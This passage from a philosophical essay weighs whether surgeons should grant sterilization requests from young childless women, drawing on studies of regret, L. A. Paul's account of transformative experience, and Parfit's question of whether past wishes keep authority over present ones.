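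Obstacles such as repeated appointments select for money, free time and stamina as well as commitment. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants are committed and 20 are not, and that half of each group can easily afford the appointments. Among committed applicants, 95% of those with money get through and 60% of those without. Among uncommitted applicants, the figures are 50% and 15%. In this invented example, the obstacle raises the share of committed people from 80% of applicants to about 91% of those who get through, but it stops 18 committed people and only 13 or 14 uncommitted ones. Surgeons who see only the patients who get through will think highly of the obstacle because they don't see the committed people it stopped.

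A study of canceled operations suggests that this is realistic. Masten, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Laparoscopic Salpingectomy Cancellations*, interviewed 15 people who had booked an operation to remove their fallopian tubes at a public hospital in Denver and then canceled. Eight still wanted the operation, two were sure that they didn't, and four were unsure. Among those who still wanted it, the most common reason for canceling was money. One said that she and her husband had not changed their minds but "couldn't afford it". Most insurance covers the operation in full, so some of these patients may have canceled over a bill they would never have received. Fewer than a quarter of the eligible patients took part, so the true proportions could be quite different, but a cancellation clearly doesn't prove a change of mind.

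Obstacles can also wear down a firm wish. One of the women in the Bronx had asked for the operation without ever getting it, and said that as a result, "I sort of no longer have the desire to go again". In the interviews about Medicaid's rule, a mother of ten recalled first signing the papers when she had her fifth son or so. She had to wait again with every later pregnancy, and had several more children before she got the operation.

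A randomized trial cited by Godcharles and colleagues makes it harder to believe that people who drop out mostly lack commitment. Patients who were scheduled quickly were ten times as likely to have their operations as patients who went through the usual process. Because patients were assigned at random, the two groups should have been about equally committed. Buturovic could reply that quick scheduling leaves less time for second thoughts, and the trial's result alone doesn't rule that out.

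A filter must also let committed people through. The University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog discusses Holly Brockwell, a British woman who had asked for sterilization every year since she was 26. When she was 29, doctors were still telling her that she was far too young. If four years of asking don't count as commitment, the doctors are using an age limit, which Buturovic's argument doesn't defend. Her point about men doesn't help someone in Brockwell's position much either, because a vasectomy does nothing for a single woman and protects a woman with a partner only while she stays with the man who had it.

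There are less burdensome ways to find people with doubts. Masten and colleagues suggest that hospital staff phone patients about two weeks before surgery, ask whether they still want it, and refer anyone worried about the cost to a financial counselor. The call could let a woman who has changed her mind cancel without embarrassment, and keep another from missing her operation over a bill her insurer would have paid.

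## Whether predicted regret is a reason against a choice

However long Ruth waits, her surgeon can't rule out regret. Premise 4 of the stability argument is that if regret is unlikely, concern for her gives no reason to withhold help. Surgeons who refuse women like her usually assume that a serious chance of regret does give a reason. Their reason for thinking so could be that regret hurts, that it is evidence of a bad choice, or that the older Ruth would have a complaint against those who made the choice possible.

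Suppose the surgeon could give Ruth a pill that guaranteed she would never regret the operation. If the only problem with regret is that it hurts, the pill solves it. If regret matters as evidence of a bad choice, the pill hides the evidence without making the choice any better. And if the older Ruth would have had a fair complaint, using a pill to stop her from making it doesn't seem to answer it.

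### Regret as pain

*A Defence of Voluntary Sterilisation* (McQueen, 2019) sets out, then rejects, the worry that regret itself harms the patient. People who regret a choice dwell on what might have been and reproach themselves, and a woman who can't reverse her sterilization may be left with these feelings. A doctor who would hesitate over an operation that left one patient in ten with chronic pain can't dismiss years of self-reproach.

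But *Autonomy, age and sterilisation requests*, an earlier article by McQueen, points out that many of the usual surveys don't record whether regret was intense or mild, or lasting or brief. A woman who says that sterilization was not a good choice may think about it every day, or only when an interviewer asks.

A surgeon who tries to imagine Ruth's regret will probably overestimate its strength. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people are good at predicting whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but they overestimate how strongly they will feel, as sports fans do even about their team's next game.

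Refusing to sterilize a woman who wants the operation can also harm her. McQueen cites Campbell's interviews with 23 childfree women who had been sterilized, 22 of whom did not regret it. Several described great relief. Some of the benefit came from the permanence that worries doctors. In another study, a woman said that having her tubes tied let her "kind of proceed with the rest of your life". A woman who fears that she will one day give in to family pressure may also prefer sterilization to an IUD, which any clinic could remove. A few dozen interviews can't establish how common such relief is, but doctors who consider the pain of regret when deciding whether to operate have to consider this relief too.

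### Regret as evidence of a mistake

At 37, Ruth will know things she can't know at 27, including what ten years without children are like. If she would then call the operation a mistake, it seems sensible to take her word for it.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the parallel idea that predicted gladness is a reason for a choice. She is deciding one evening whether to work on a philosophy paper or go to a movie. She realizes she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. Her reasoning seems sound, but the same reasoning can mislead a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl correctly predicts that if she has the baby, she will love him and won't wish she had waited. She should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

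Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't then be worse placed to know the facts or judge what matters. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a question doesn't change. Reasonable preferences can change because people come to love particular people. The mother reasonably prefers a world with her son in it because she loves him. The fourteen-year-old girl doesn't love him yet, so she doesn't have this reason for having him.

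In Harman's view, predicted gladness is usually still a good guide. Someone choosing between working on a paper and seeing a movie should work on the paper because that is better, and she will be glad she did for the same reason. Predicted gladness is not a good guide when it comes from love for someone who would not otherwise have existed, when it rests on misleading evidence, or when the person can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have become.

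The strength of the predicted gladness doesn't make it a reason for the choice either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she has the child, she will be passionately glad of it. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. A surgeon who turns Ruth away because she would adore her children makes the same mistake as someone who tells this woman to have a fifth child because she would be glad of it.

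Harman leaves open whether regret can mislead in the same way. It would if there were "reasonable aversions", which would make it reasonable to wish one had not done something even though it was the right choice and turned out for the best. She considers torture as an example but doubts that it works, because a mother who had to undergo torture to save her child would hardly be reasonable to regret it.

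Regret after sterilization may therefore be better evidence than a parent's gladness. A parent is glad partly because she loves a child who exists, while a woman who regrets her operation has no such child to distort her judgment. But other attachments can have a similar effect. Suppose that at 36 Ruth falls in love with a man who longs for children, and wishes she could have them with him. Her wish is reasonable, but it depends on a man she had not met at 27. Being fertile might now really be better for her, so this isn't quite a reasonable aversion in Harman's sense. But her wish doesn't show that she misjudged anything when she chose. Changes of partner were behind much of the regret in the French and German studies of sterilization, so cases like this are probably common.

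Regret is still some evidence of a bad decision. Suppose that 80 of 100 women decide well, knowing the facts and choosing for themselves, while 20 decide under pressure or misunderstand the operation. If 8% of the first group and 40% of the second come to regret it, about 14 women will regret it, 8 of them from the second group. Someone who knows only that a woman regrets her operation should raise their estimate of the chance that she decided badly from 20% to about 56%. But Ruth's surgeon can check for pressure and misunderstanding directly, by asking her before the operation. Once the surgeon is satisfied that Ruth is one of the 80, Ruth still has an 8% chance of regret, but that chance is no longer a sign that she is deciding badly.

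### The later self's complaint

The older Ruth might have a complaint even if the younger Ruth decided well. She has to live with a choice that she can't undo and wouldn't make now. If a stranger had made that choice for her, she would clearly have a complaint.

People sometimes have to act now for wants they will have later. A woman of 27 who cares nothing about her old age still has reason to save for it. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such cases were a problem for subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons come from her desires. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. Saving for old age is an easy case because Ruth will almost certainly need the money, whereas she may never want a child.

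If the surgeon refuses, there will also be an older Ruth. She may be 37 and have spent ten years on contraceptives that made her ill, or have had an abortion that she badly wanted to avoid. She could complain too. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, uses a story about a French circus clown to explain why one must consider both women. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically. As an old man, he blessed his father for it on television.

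Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he could have predicted his son's gratitude. His mistake was to consider only how his son would feel with broken legs, not how he would feel growing up with sound ones. Howard holds that a person's later attitudes can help justify what other people do to him, but only if those people compare his attitudes in all the relevant futures. A surgeon reasons like the clown's father when refusing Ruth because she will be grateful one day, or when operating only because sterilized women seldom complain. Howard writes mainly about parents deciding for children too young to decide for themselves. Other people have even less excuse to rely on future gratitude when the person is an adult who can say what she wants.

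Benn and Lupton, who described the London manager, saw no reason to rank a woman's possible future wishes above her actual present ones. They added that people can become more foolish with age, which is true but doesn't show that the older woman's wishes don't matter. Whether she has a complaint against anyone else also depends on how they treated her. She has good reason to be angry if the surgeon hid the chance of regret or hurried her into the operation, but it is harder to see what the surgeon did wrong if she knew the risk and insisted.

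### McQueen's argument

McQueen argues that doctors should agree to sterilize a competent, informed woman even if she may regret it. The argument of the two articles can be set out in four premises.

1. Whether a choice is justified depends on the chooser's reasons, values and information when she makes it.
2. Later regret therefore does not show that the choice was wrong.
3. Nobody can be sure how they will change, so being autonomous, or in charge of one's own life, includes being allowed to make justified choices that one may regret.
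4. If concern for a woman's welfare counts against the operation, respect for her autonomy outweighs it.

So the possibility of regret is not a good enough reason to refuse her. The argument doesn't cover every request. A woman who plans to have children later has no good reason to ask for sterilization, and McQueen thinks a doctor may turn her down.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to doubt the first premise. He imagined a version of Gauguin who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams argued that if Gauguin succeeds, he will be unable to regret leaving them, and this will justify his decision after the fact. If so, failure could presumably undo a justification, and a doctor would have to worry about how Ruth's choice will look in twenty years.

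Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, replies that being unable to regret a decision does not justify it. By regret he means "all-in regret", a settled preference that things had gone otherwise. Its opposite is affirmation. People affirm those they love and the projects that give their lives meaning, and this commits them to affirming whatever had to happen for those people and projects to exist. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. A woman who had a baby at fourteen made the wrong decision and may remember it with pain, but she can't regret it in this sense, because her child would not exist without it.

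In *Replies*, Wallace concludes from this idea that philosophers who love their work at elite universities may be committed to affirming the oppression and inequality that shaped those institutions. He admits that this is provocative. López, in *Regrettable experiences and the affirmation of life*, objects that people can affirm their lives while doing justice to their reasons for regret. So Wallace may exaggerate the conflict between affirmation and regret. But neither view helps Williams, since nobody thinks that a professor's love of her job justifies the oppression behind it.

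McQueen supports the third premise by comparing sterilization with other choices. Surgeons enlarge breasts and remove kidneys for donation although patients may regret it. The British criteria for IVF don't mention regret, although some people regret having children. Doctors could be consistent by being more cautious about all these procedures, but hardly anyone wants clinics to refuse IVF to a healthy couple because they might regret becoming parents.

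Lanphier and Fyfe (2025), in *Transformative Experiences, Anticipatory Regret, and Informed Consent*, go further and argue that clinicians should not raise the risk of regret when they seek a patient's consent. They think it can be useful for Ruth to ask herself whether she might regret the operation. If she feels a pang when she pictures herself childless at 45, she has learned something about what she values now. But they argue that clinicians who raise the question tend to be expressing their own view of what women should want. They compare two studies that found similar rates of regret after vasectomy and tubal ligation. The vasectomy study described regret as very rare and didn't recommend counseling about it, while Danvers and Evans, who studied tubal ligation, recommended telling patients how unpredictable their future desires are.

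That is a good reason to treat men and women alike, but a weaker reason to say nothing about regret. Lanphier and Fyfe also argue that statistics about other patients can't show how a particular woman will feel. Infection rates can't show whether her wound will become infected either, yet surgeons rightly disclose them. Ruth may not know that regret is more common among women whose partners were keener on the operation than they were, and she might find that useful.

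### Well-being as a whole

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute because it gives welfare so little weight. The comparison with fertility treatment can also support a more moderate argument that gives welfare more weight. Doctors urge women who want sterilization to consider future regret, but they don't urge women who want fertility treatment to question their wish for a child. Some difference is fair, since regret is probably more common after sterilization. But a doctor who cares about a patient's future should care about how well her whole life will go, and regret is only one part of that. If women who choose to have no children live at least as happily as mothers, the difference in how doctors advise the two groups is too large.

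McQueen cites a review which found that parents of grown children were no better off than adults who had never had children, and a study of 72 women in which those who had chosen to be childless reported higher well-being and fewer regrets than mothers. This is modest evidence about Ruth, since women who choose to have no children may be happy without them because they never wanted any. It would be better to compare women who asked for sterilization and got it with similar women whose doctors refused.

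Harman's point about love is another reason not to rely on regret alone. A mother who would have been happier without children may still be unable to wish she had none, because she loves the ones she has. A sterilized woman has no child to keep her from regretting her choice, so regret rates will make parenthood look better than it is, and doctors who go by them will tend to steer women toward it.

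Unlike McQueen's argument, this one could also support a reason against Ruth's operation. If a doctor had strong evidence that she would be much less happy afterward, that would count against operating even if she would never regret it.

### Making peace with what cannot change

People often come to accept what they can't undo. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) tested this with photography students choosing which of their prints to keep. The students expected that being able to change their minds would not affect how much they liked the prints, but those who could change their minds liked their prints less than those who couldn't. Gilbert and Ebert conclude that people prefer changeable decisions because they don't realize they may be happier with unchangeable ones.

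If the same is true of contraception, an IUD might leave Ruth less content than surgery would, because she could always reconsider. But keeping the wrong photograph matters very little, so the experiment is weak evidence about losing one's fertility. Lanphier and Fyfe describe a closer case from the Turnaway Study, which followed Americans for five years after they sought abortions. At first, those who could not get an abortion and raised the child regretted being turned away, but this regret faded.

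Adaptation makes low rates of regret ambiguous. Suppose that 20 of 100 sterilized women would have had better lives if they had stayed fertile, but 12 of them adapt so well that they no longer regret the operation. A survey would then find a regret rate of 8%. That is the right figure for a doctor who worries only about the pain of regret, since the other 12 women aren't in pain, but it is far below the 20% who would have been better off without the operation, which another doctor might want to know.

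Wallace's account suggests one way this might happen. A sterilized woman may marry a man who never wanted children, or build a career she could not have combined with raising them. She can't wholeheartedly wish she hadn't had the operation if that would mean losing her husband or her work. Her contentment may be justified, but it doesn't show that she chose the better life.

The same caution applies to women whose doctors refuse to sterilize them. Some will have children and, judging by the Turnaway Study, be glad they did. A surgeon who dismisses sterilized women's contentment as mere adaptation can't then cite these mothers' contentment as proof that refusing them was right.

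### A 12% chance of regret

Suppose that Ruth has a 12% chance of regretting the operation. To decide whether that is too high, she has to compare the operation with the best contraceptive she could use instead until she is 50. Let b be how much better the operation makes each year, on a well-being scale from 0 to 10. If she comes to regret it, suppose that she does so at 35, after eight good years. From then on she loses the benefit, and the regret makes each of the next k years worse by r. Her expected gain from the operation is:

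0.88 × 23b + 0.12 × (8b − k × r)

The table uses invented values. She loses half a point a year for five years if her regret is mild, and two points a year for thirty years if it is severe.

| Ruth's alternative | If she regrets it | Expected gain, in points added up over the years | Chance of regret above which the operation is not worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other method suits her badly (b = 0.5) | Mild | +10.3 | None |
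| Every other method suits her badly (b = 0.5) | Severe | +3.4 | 17% |
| An IUD suits her almost as well (b = 0.1) | Mild | +1.8 | 58% |
| An IUD suits her almost as well (b = 0.1) | Severe | −5.1 | 4% |

The chance of regret is 12% in every row, but only in the last is the operation expected to do more harm than good. In the first row, it would be worth having even if she were certain to regret it, because eight years of relief outweigh five years of mild regret. It would not be worth having if that certain regret began after only two years.

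Premise 4 covers only how likely regret is, which these figures show isn't enough. Even a 5% chance of regret can count against the operation if the regret would be severe and an IUD would do nearly as well. The surgeon may know more than Ruth about the chance of regret, but Ruth knows more about what life on other contraceptives is like. Neither knows how severe her regret would be, but people tend to adapt and to overestimate how strongly they will feel, which suggests that thirty years of severe regret is less likely than it may seem.

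Someone who takes the later self's complaint seriously may object to adding up the years, since Ruth's relief at 29 doesn't help her at 45. But both years are part of her own life, and people make similar trades when they borrow money to enjoy something now and pay for it later.

In the last row, a doctor who decides by welfare has a reason to recommend the IUD and perhaps to decline to operate. McQueen would let Ruth decide, provided she understood the odds and still had good reasons for wanting the operation. In the first three rows, the doctor and McQueen can agree to help her. Owen's case is easier still. If he had a 12% chance of regretting his tattoo, he could shorten the regret by having the tattoo lasered off, or cover it with a sleeve, so even modest pleasure in it would probably make it worth having.

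## Choices that change the person who makes them

The last section ended by scoring each of Ruth's future years, as if she could estimate at 27 how good her possible lives would be. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that such estimates are impossible for some choices, and her main example is having a child. Her argument matters for premise 3 of the stability argument, that a person who acts on a lasting wish won't regret it. If a choice changes what someone cares about, her earlier wishes may be a poor guide to how she will feel about it afterwards.

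### Paul's argument

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) describes how people usually decide whether to have a child. They imagine what life with a child would be like for them, compare it with life without one, and choose whichever seems better. This roughly follows the standard rule in decision theory, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul accepts that ordinary people can only approximate these values.

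Paul objects that people can understand some experiences only by having them. She borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves the room and sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she can't tell whether she will find it thrilling or frightening, or how strongly she will feel. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person deeply, for example by giving her very different basic preferences. A first taste of Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative, but Paul thinks that having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

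Her argument about parenthood has five steps.

1. To choose rationally by imagining the outcomes, a person needs at least a rough idea of how good each would be for her.
2. How good it would be for her to have a child depends largely on what having one is like.
3. She can't know what that is like until she has a child.
4. So she can't give having a child even a rough value.
5. Without that value, she can't compare having a child with staying childless.

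Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose to have a child or to stay childless in this way. The personal change adds another difficulty, because a parent may judge her life by different standards from those she had when she chose it.

Rules for choosing under ignorance don't solve the problem. A cautious diner who has eaten both steak and seafood can order steak because she knows a bad steak is better than bad seafood. But if she has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it, she doesn't know how bad the worst case is, even if she calls it "disgusting".

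The argument applies only to choices that depend on what an outcome would be like. McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, mentions a queen who decides to have a child because the throne needs an heir. The London manager who asked for sterilization also had reasons that did not depend on what having a child would be like, including the risk that pregnancy posed to her heart. However, Paul warns that the experience of having a child might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else.

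### Big decisions

Paul draws on earlier work by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. An Oxford University Press blog article (2021) illustrates her category of small decisions with a shopper who has no reason to prefer any of several identical boxes of corn flakes and simply picks one. In a middle-sized decision, people compare the options using values they already have. A big decision may change those values, so it is unclear whether to use the old ones or the new ones.

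Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Before he had the child, he hadn't wanted to acquire the preferences he was later glad to have. She asks who is in a position to say whether he chose rightly.

This man had correctly predicted how he would change, so ignorance was not his problem. Even a perfect description of fatherhood would have left him unsure whether to go by his old values or his new ones. Ruth would be in the same position if someone convinced her that she would love being a mother, because she might still not want to become the person who would love it.

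### What other people's experience can show

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that people can judge how good or bad an experience would be without knowing what it is like. People who have never been tortured know that torture is terrible. The paper imagines a fairground closet that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have gone in, and all of them greatly valued it. A new visitor could reasonably try it without knowing what happens inside. If half of the people who eat durian like it and half find it slightly nauseating, someone who has never tried it can assume an even chance of liking it and decide whether to take the risk.

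Mary can also learn from people's behavior and from similar experiences. If she hates soy sauce and anchovies, she will probably hate Vegemite. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's original argument would rule out far too much. Accepting a first date might eventually lead to parenthood, so by Paul's reasoning nobody could rationally accept one.

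Sharadin (2015) also thinks that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that his reply starts with what people can know about parenthood without having tried it, such as that parents usually lose sleep and have less money. Many people already know how it feels to be tired and short of money. But someone who reasoned only from these hardships would leave out the love that parents say makes up for them.

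Paul considers whether people could rely on surveys of well-being. When she wrote, many measures suggested that parents with children at home were less satisfied on average than people without children. Anyone who went by these averages would have to stay childless, whatever she wanted, which Paul finds bizarre. Paul also imagines a case in which the statistics favor having children, and Anne has a child only for that reason, though she has always thought a child would make her miserable. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing strange in Anne's choice, because she has learned something about what would satisfy her own preferences.

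Other people's reports are evidence, but Anne also needs to know whether those people were like her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar point by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose 50% of women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50%.

Ruth faces this problem when mothers tell her she would love having children, since most of them probably wanted children beforehand. Suppose 95% of mothers had wanted a child, and 90% of these are glad they had one, compared with only 60% of the others. Then 88.5% of all mothers are glad, far above the 60% rate for women like Ruth. Some of that gladness would also come from love for a particular child, and, as Harman argued, such gladness doesn't show that having the child was the better choice.

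Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli in which people's forecasts of their feelings were no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This is evidence against treating parenthood as uniquely unpredictable. But the forecasts may still be inaccurate, because people often misjudge how strongly they will feel even about familiar events.

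Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, argues that people can roughly estimate the value of parenthood, partly because it doesn't depend only on how parenthood feels. Having a child can also create a loving family and bring a valuable life into the world. Someone who has never had a child can therefore know that parenthood is better than being skinned alive. But Ruth has to compare parenthood with a life she already enjoys, and she can't tell from a rough estimate which is better.

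### Choosing without a forecast

A preference may be rational even if the person can't forecast the outcome. Villiger describes a common approach in economics under which preferences are rational if they are consistent with one another. Ruth's wish could easily pass that test, but so could a foolish wish, and the test doesn't help someone who hasn't made up her mind.

Paul's own solution, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, is to choose based on whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. Ruth can't know what being a parent would be like, but she can know whether she wants to find out and to discover who she would become. If she doesn't, she can rationally decline. Villiger reports several objections. If the unknown experience of parenthood could outweigh every other consideration, it could outweigh the value of discovery too. The solution also gives little help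 to someone choosing between two transformative lives, because she would discover something new in either.

McQueen accepts that the wish to discover can be one reason among others, but thinks it should often carry little weight, especially when a choice affects other people. A child might reasonably hope that his parents had a better reason for having him than curiosity about themselves. McQueen recommends that people also consider their practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles they endorse. Ruth could then justify staying childless by the life she is committed to, without imagining motherhood. But parenthood might change that identity, so this approach can show that her choice makes sense now, but not that she will always be content with it.

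The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise between a person's present and future selves. An article from Oxford University Press shows why considering only the present self may be a mistake. Someone who loves Disney World might pay a lot for a one-year pass that becomes valid when he turns 80, although he will probably care much less about it by then. Considering only a future self can also seem wrong. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* points out that people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child sometimes become completely devoted to it. It would be odd if their earlier indifference therefore counted for nothing.

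Pettigrew's method scores each possible life by taking a weighted average of how much the person would value it at different times if she lived it. Suppose Ruth now rates a childless life at 8 out of 10 and parenthood at 3. If she stays childless, she will go on rating that life at 8, so its average is 8. If she becomes a parent, she will come to rate parenthood at 9. With weight w on her present self, parenthood scores:

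3w + 9(1 − w)

With equal weights, parenthood scores 6 and childlessness scores 8, so Ruth should stay childless. Parenthood scores higher only if her present self has less than a sixth of the weight. If she instead has a 60% chance of coming to rate parenthood at 9 and a 40% chance of coming to rate it at 2, her expected future rating is only 6.2, and parenthood scores below 8 whatever the weights.

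The method shows what the answer depends on, but Ruth still has to choose the weights and compare ratings made by very different selves. She also has to forecast how she would rate parenthood, which Paul says she can't do. If her future self gets most of the weight, Ruth could make almost any life score well by taking a drug that made her adore it.

Chang proposes that a choice can itself change the person who makes it. She imagines a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone. The surgeon's decision may change who she is before she treats any patients there. Chang argues that a person can create new reasons for choosing an option by committing to it. If so, Ruth may have committed herself to a childless life over her twelve years and gained reasons to continue it, in addition to repeatedly predicting that she will be happier without children.

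One objection is that people can't create reasons just by making decisions. A gangster doesn't acquire a good reason to shoot an enemy's kneecaps by deciding to do it. Chang replies that this power to create reasons has limits. Even so, Ruth might not keep her commitment, and she could make the same commitment without having surgery. Her surgeon also can't easily tell whether she has committed herself or has just never reconsidered.

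### What a childless record is evidence of

Ruth's twelve-year record is weak evidence of how she would feel as a mother, just as a single woman's record is weak evidence of what she would want with a partner who longed for children. Ruth hasn't been a mother during those years, so neither they nor another twelve years without children could show whether she would be a devoted mother or an unhappy one.

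Her record is much better evidence about childless life, because she has lived it. She knows how she likes to spend her evenings and money, and whether she feels that something is missing. Paul's argument gives no reason to discount this knowledge.

Premise 3 depends mainly on how Ruth will feel if she stays childless. Having a child might have made her a devoted mother, but she won't have that experience if she stays childless. Even if she would have loved her child, that is weak evidence that she will regret the operation. She could miss a better life without ever regretting it. Despite this objection, the stability argument can still support the prediction that she won't regret the operation, but it doesn't establish that a childless life is the best one for her.

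A long-held preference is better support for staying in a familiar life than for starting an unfamiliar one. If a woman has wanted a child for twelve years and asks for fertility treatment, her record shows how much she wants to be a mother, but she has never been one. Bodin (2023) notes in *'It wasn't what I was suited for'* that earlier research often linked parental regret to unfulfilled expectations, such as finding it much harder than expected to care for children.

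The difference is one of degree, because Ruth knows only what childless life is like up to 27. At 60, her parents may be dead and her friends may be busy with grandchildren. Rushton adds in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* that someone who decides in her early twenties to avoid transformative experiences will also be a different person by middle age. But Ruth would get to know the later parts of a childless life gradually, while a new parent faces most of the change at once.

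Paul would say that Ruth's choice to decline parenthood is as uninformed as a choice to accept it. If Ruth values childless life at 7 and parenthood might be anywhere from 0 to 10, she can't tell which is better. That is a problem if she wants the best life, but if she only wants one that is good enough, she can choose the life at 7 without knowing how good the other would be. This is a sensible way to decide against an experiment that she can't end and that would involve a child, although a person who always reasoned this way would never try anything new while she was content.

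A surgeon who tells Ruth "you can't know until you've had one" may be right, but this doesn't justify asking her to wait, because she won't learn what being a parent is like by spending another year without a child. The surgeon could make the same remark to a childless woman of 45, or to a couple asking for IVF.

### Whether sterilization and tattoos are transformative

Owen will learn what a tattoo needle feels like and what it is like to see a permanent picture on his arm, so his first tattoo will be epistemically transformative in a small way, like a first taste of Vegemite. It probably won't change what he cares about. Some people get tattoos when they convert to a religion or join a gang, but then the new way of life accounts for most of the change. Owen's current preferences are therefore fairly good evidence of what he will want once he has the tattoo, apart from the ordinary changes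 that come with age.

Sterilization is also much less transformative than parenthood. If Ruth has used reliable contraception for years, she already knows what it is like to have sex without expecting to become pregnant. The surgery and its permanence would be new to her, and the permanence could affect her more than she expects, since some women in the studies McQueen cites felt great relief and found it easier to get on with their lives. But the operation would affect who she becomes mainly by making a different transformative experience, having a child, much less likely.

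Whether parenthood would be transformative depends partly on what someone has already done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replied that someone with enough experience of this kind may already have gone through the transformation. A helper can ask Ruth whether she has had such experience. If she largely raised a baby brother from the age of 15, her twelve years of not wanting children are better evidence about parenthood than they would be without that experience.

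### Women who said they would never have children

For *Facets of Agency in Stories of Transforming From Childless by Choice*, Moore (2017) interviewed mothers who had once told others that they never wanted children. Their stories involved accidental conception, ambiguous desire or a deliberate decision to have a child, and often more than one of these. The influences they mentioned included biological urges, their partners' wishes and the stigma of abortion.

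These different routes to motherhood matter when a helper estimates Ruth's risk of regret. A woman who conceives by accident may not have changed her mind before the pregnancy. If she comes to adore her child, sterilization would have prevented both the child and the change in her. A woman with mixed feelings may never have been as sure as she sounded, and a helper could often discover this by asking. The clearest case for caution is a woman who comes to want a baby and deliberately tries for one, because an earlier sterilization would have stood in her way. Panel studies that only count births group all these women together, so they may exaggerate how many would have regretted being sterilized.

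A deliberate decision to have a baby doesn't always mean that a woman has come to want one. Bodin interviewed 29 Swedish parents who regretted having children, and looked closely at six mothers who said they had never wanted any. Every parent that one of them, Rebecca, knew had told her that nobody regrets it. She began to think she might be overwhelmed by love if she had a child, or regret missing her chance if she didn't. She and her husband made what she called an intellectual decision to have children. Wilma had a baby because she felt like an outsider in her husband's existing family. Amanda had unprotected sex once and left the result to fate, while Frida stopped using contraception partly because people had convinced her she was unlikely to conceive. A violent partner pressured Jonna into having a child.

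Kerstin, who was in her eighties when Bodin interviewed her, had welcomed the news that she might be infertile. Her gynecologist told her that she would regret not having children and suggested medication to help her conceive. Kerstin had no argument against this except that she didn't feel like it, so she took the medication and became a mother, which she came to regret.

Several of the six women had hoped that their feelings about motherhood would change after the birth. All six managed to care for their children, but none came to see motherhood as the meaning of life or as worth any sacrifice. Some told Bodin that they loved their children and still regretted becoming parents.

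Bodin recruited people because they regretted parenthood, so her study can't show how often such regret occurs. The women may also remember their earlier reluctance as firmer than it was. But their accounts are good evidence that motherhood doesn't change every woman's mind. If Ruth's surgeon tells her that she would feel differently once she had a baby, Ruth can reply that Rebecca and Amanda had hoped for that change and still regretted becoming mothers.

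## Whether past wishes have authority over present ones

So far, Ruth's twelve-year record has mattered only as evidence of how she will feel later. But a surgeon might think that a wish held for so long deserves respect in itself. Premise 1 of the stability argument, that the wish has lasted for a long time, would then give a reason to help her without any forecast of her later feelings.

Suppose the surgeon knew for certain that Ruth and her cousin would never want children. Ruth has felt this way for years, while her cousin decided last Tuesday. If a long record matters only as evidence of future wishes, the surgeon has equally good reason to help both women. Anyone who thinks Ruth still has the better claim must believe that past wishes count in themselves.

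Ruth's case can't settle whether past wishes have authority over present ones, because she still wants what she used to want. Philosophers have therefore looked at wishes that people have dropped.

### The wish to be a poet

Between the ages of 7 and 24, Derek Parfit wanted more than anything to be a poet. He knew other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. Then he lost the desire, though he never came to think poetry mattered less. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether having wanted this for seventeen years gives him a reason to write poems now. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that it does.

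Parfit chose the example of his past wish to be a poet to exclude two easier explanations of why a past desire may give no reason to act now. One is that the desire was conditional on its own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to swim only if he still feels like it then, so the desire has no claim on him once it has gone. The other is that the person has changed her view of what is worth wanting. Parfit thinks she can rationally ignore the old desire, since it rested on a value she now rejects. His wish to be a poet was not conditional, and he never rejected the value behind it, but it still doesn't seem to give him a reason to write.

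Parfit makes an exception for people who regard their change of mind as a corruption. He says that many poets choose worse and worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. A poet who knows this about herself should trust her earlier taste. But she still believes that her earlier taste was better, so her present belief gives the old judgment its authority.

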